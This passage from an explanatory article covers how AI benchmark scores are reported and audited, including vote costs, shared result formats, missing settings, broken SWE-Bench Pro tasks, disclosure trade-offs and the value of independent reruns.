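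Customers can also use the full version to decide whether the vote is worth its price. For every 100 problems, the default setup costs $3 and solves 71. Spending $7 more on the tuned prompt and highest effort solves another five. Adding the vote solves eight more for an extra $150, or about $19 per additional correct answer. An engineering firm might pay that if a wrong answer could ruin a part, but a student checking homework would not.

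Prompt engineering explains only a small part of the 13-point gain between the first row and the last. The tuned prompt contributed 2 points, and the vote contributed 8. Because all four rows use the same 300 problems, the gaps between them are more certain than the margins of error on the individual scores suggest.

### Result formats and audit trails

A short statement is enough for someone reading about one model, but comparing hundreds of models requires records that a program can read. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a shared format and a public database for such records. Each record describes one test run, including who ran it, where the result came from, how the tester accessed the model, which settings applied and how the metric works. An optional second file can hold every prompt, response and score. OpenEval, a related project, organizes its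 repository around individual test items.

The format lets the database keep conflicting results as valid records. For example, it can hold both of LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores, 63.7% and 48.8%, along with the different testing software used for each. Researchers can also compare scores with costs. In one agent benchmark, GPT-5.4 reached the same accuracy in two harnesses, Codex and OpenClaw, but Codex was cheaper and faster on average.

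A reporting format can't supply details that nobody published. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results in 31 source formats. When Batzner and colleagues weighted each format equally, only 23% of records included the temperature, and only 27% included the service or company that ran the model. The database also contains only runs that somebody chose to submit, so it won't show the prompts a developer tried and abandoned unless the developer records them.

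*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used this format to audit about 102,000 public results. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Every combination involving an agent benchmark lacked the limits on the agent's run. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 17% on average.

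The audit may understate how much developers disclose. Much of its data comes from automatic conversion and leaderboards, so a setting that a company published in a footnote could count as missing. But anyone who compares models using these records would miss that setting too.

A score report should document the benchmark as well as the test run. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should report how people checked the tasks and what they removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, precautions against leaks into training data, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, developers should publish a second score for that part.

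Ganhotra's main example is OpenAI, which in February 2026 stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified for judging the strongest coding models and suggested SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew that suggestion after its audit found about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken. OpenAI didn't publish a list of the broken tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate scores without them.

Those labels would be useful because scores on the public tasks had risen to 80.3%. If 70% of the tasks are sound, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have remembered the official fixes or guessed what the tests checked for, or some tests may have been broken in ways that let it pass. A second score on only the sound tasks would show how much the broken ones affected the result.

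Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. In its announcement of GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without explaining how it chose or checked the tasks. Readers couldn't interpret that number even with a complete description of the prompt and settings.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

The six disclosures that belong beside the score reveal very little about a company's prompts and harness, which it may regard as trade secrets. A competitor gains almost nothing from learning that the invented 84% came from a vote over 16 attempts, and customers would see the price anyway. A company that wants to keep its harness private can add a score from a public one. Outsiders can reproduce the second score, while the first still measures what customers can buy.

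Some details are hazardous, not just valuable. STREAM allows an independent party to vouch for details that developers withhold. McCaslin and colleagues also show what partial disclosure can look like, using an invented question about modifying a pathogen. The example hides the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps, but keeps what the answer must cover, the approximate length of the hidden passages and how the question ranks in difficulty. Readers can judge the kind of task without learning how to do it.

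The same arrangement could cover trade secrets, though readers would have to trust the independent party. Its statement should therefore confirm specific facts, such as the number of prompts tried and whether the final items were held out. A general assurance that somebody reviewed the test would add little.

The main worry for small teams is the effort reporting takes. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that filling in forms by hand duplicates work and that evaluators have been slow to adopt them. Both their system and *Every Eval Ever* therefore accept incomplete records, and conversion programs can fill in many fields from the logs of common testing software.

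The extra test runs can also be cheap. In the invented example, the vote cost $480 for 300 problems. The single-attempt score for the same setup adds no cost, because the tester can average the 16 attempts already made. The run at default settings adds $9. Reporting the spread over five prompt variants is more of a burden because it takes about five times as many runs, so it is reasonable to expect it mainly from teams that claim their model is robust.

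Publishing prompts could also leak test questions into the training data of later models. Testers can avoid this by publishing a template with a placeholder for the question, which Korn and colleagues' guideline allows. If the few-shot examples come from practice items, the tester can publish those too. Full responses are harder to release because they often repeat the question. For a private benchmark, the developer could publish a mark for each numbered item and share the text only with a trusted tester. Outsiders could then recalculate averages and error bars, but they couldn't look for grading mistakes like the one Karmakar and Chatterjee found.

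Even a complete appendix doesn't help readers who never open it. The policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed had little time to piece together technical details, so the default view on the researchers' site describes missing fields in plain sentences, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Interviewees mostly liked the system, but the researchers haven't yet tested systematically whether it helps readers interpret scores correctly.

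People also copy scores without their notes. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a way to show a score on a model's page with a link to the full record. That link will be lost when someone copies the score onto a presentation slide, so the label should include the most important condition, in words a newcomer can understand. The confusion over Grok 3 suggests that "84% (vote of 16)" would be clearer than "84% cons@16".

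### What only a rerun can settle

Readers of the invented report have to trust the company's claim that it tried 30 prompts and not 300. A tester who runs the winning setup on new problems doesn't need to know the true number. An independent tester can also run both models in the same harness, which would give the fair comparison that the company's report lacks.

Reruns can reveal faults that the original testers missed. Batzner and colleagues repeated 14 of HELM's benchmarks with three models and compared the results item by item. On one benchmark, the same published recipe produced a different set of test examples because the software that prepared the data had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official responses from the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced text and a low but non-zero score. Exposing either problem required a rerun and the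 individual responses as well as the published recipe.

Such checks are uncommon. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their data had a score from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences could be due to chance, since the 5% threshold is not adjusted for benchmark size. Scores reported only by the developer are most common on agent benchmarks, where the harness can change the result most.

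Companies may update a model without notice, so a rerun should use the exact version tested while it is still available. Independent testers rarely have the budget to repeat everything, so the default single-attempt score is a sensible place to start. In the invented example, checking that score would cost $9. If the result were far from 71%, the tester would have good reason to look for the cause before spending $480 on the vote.
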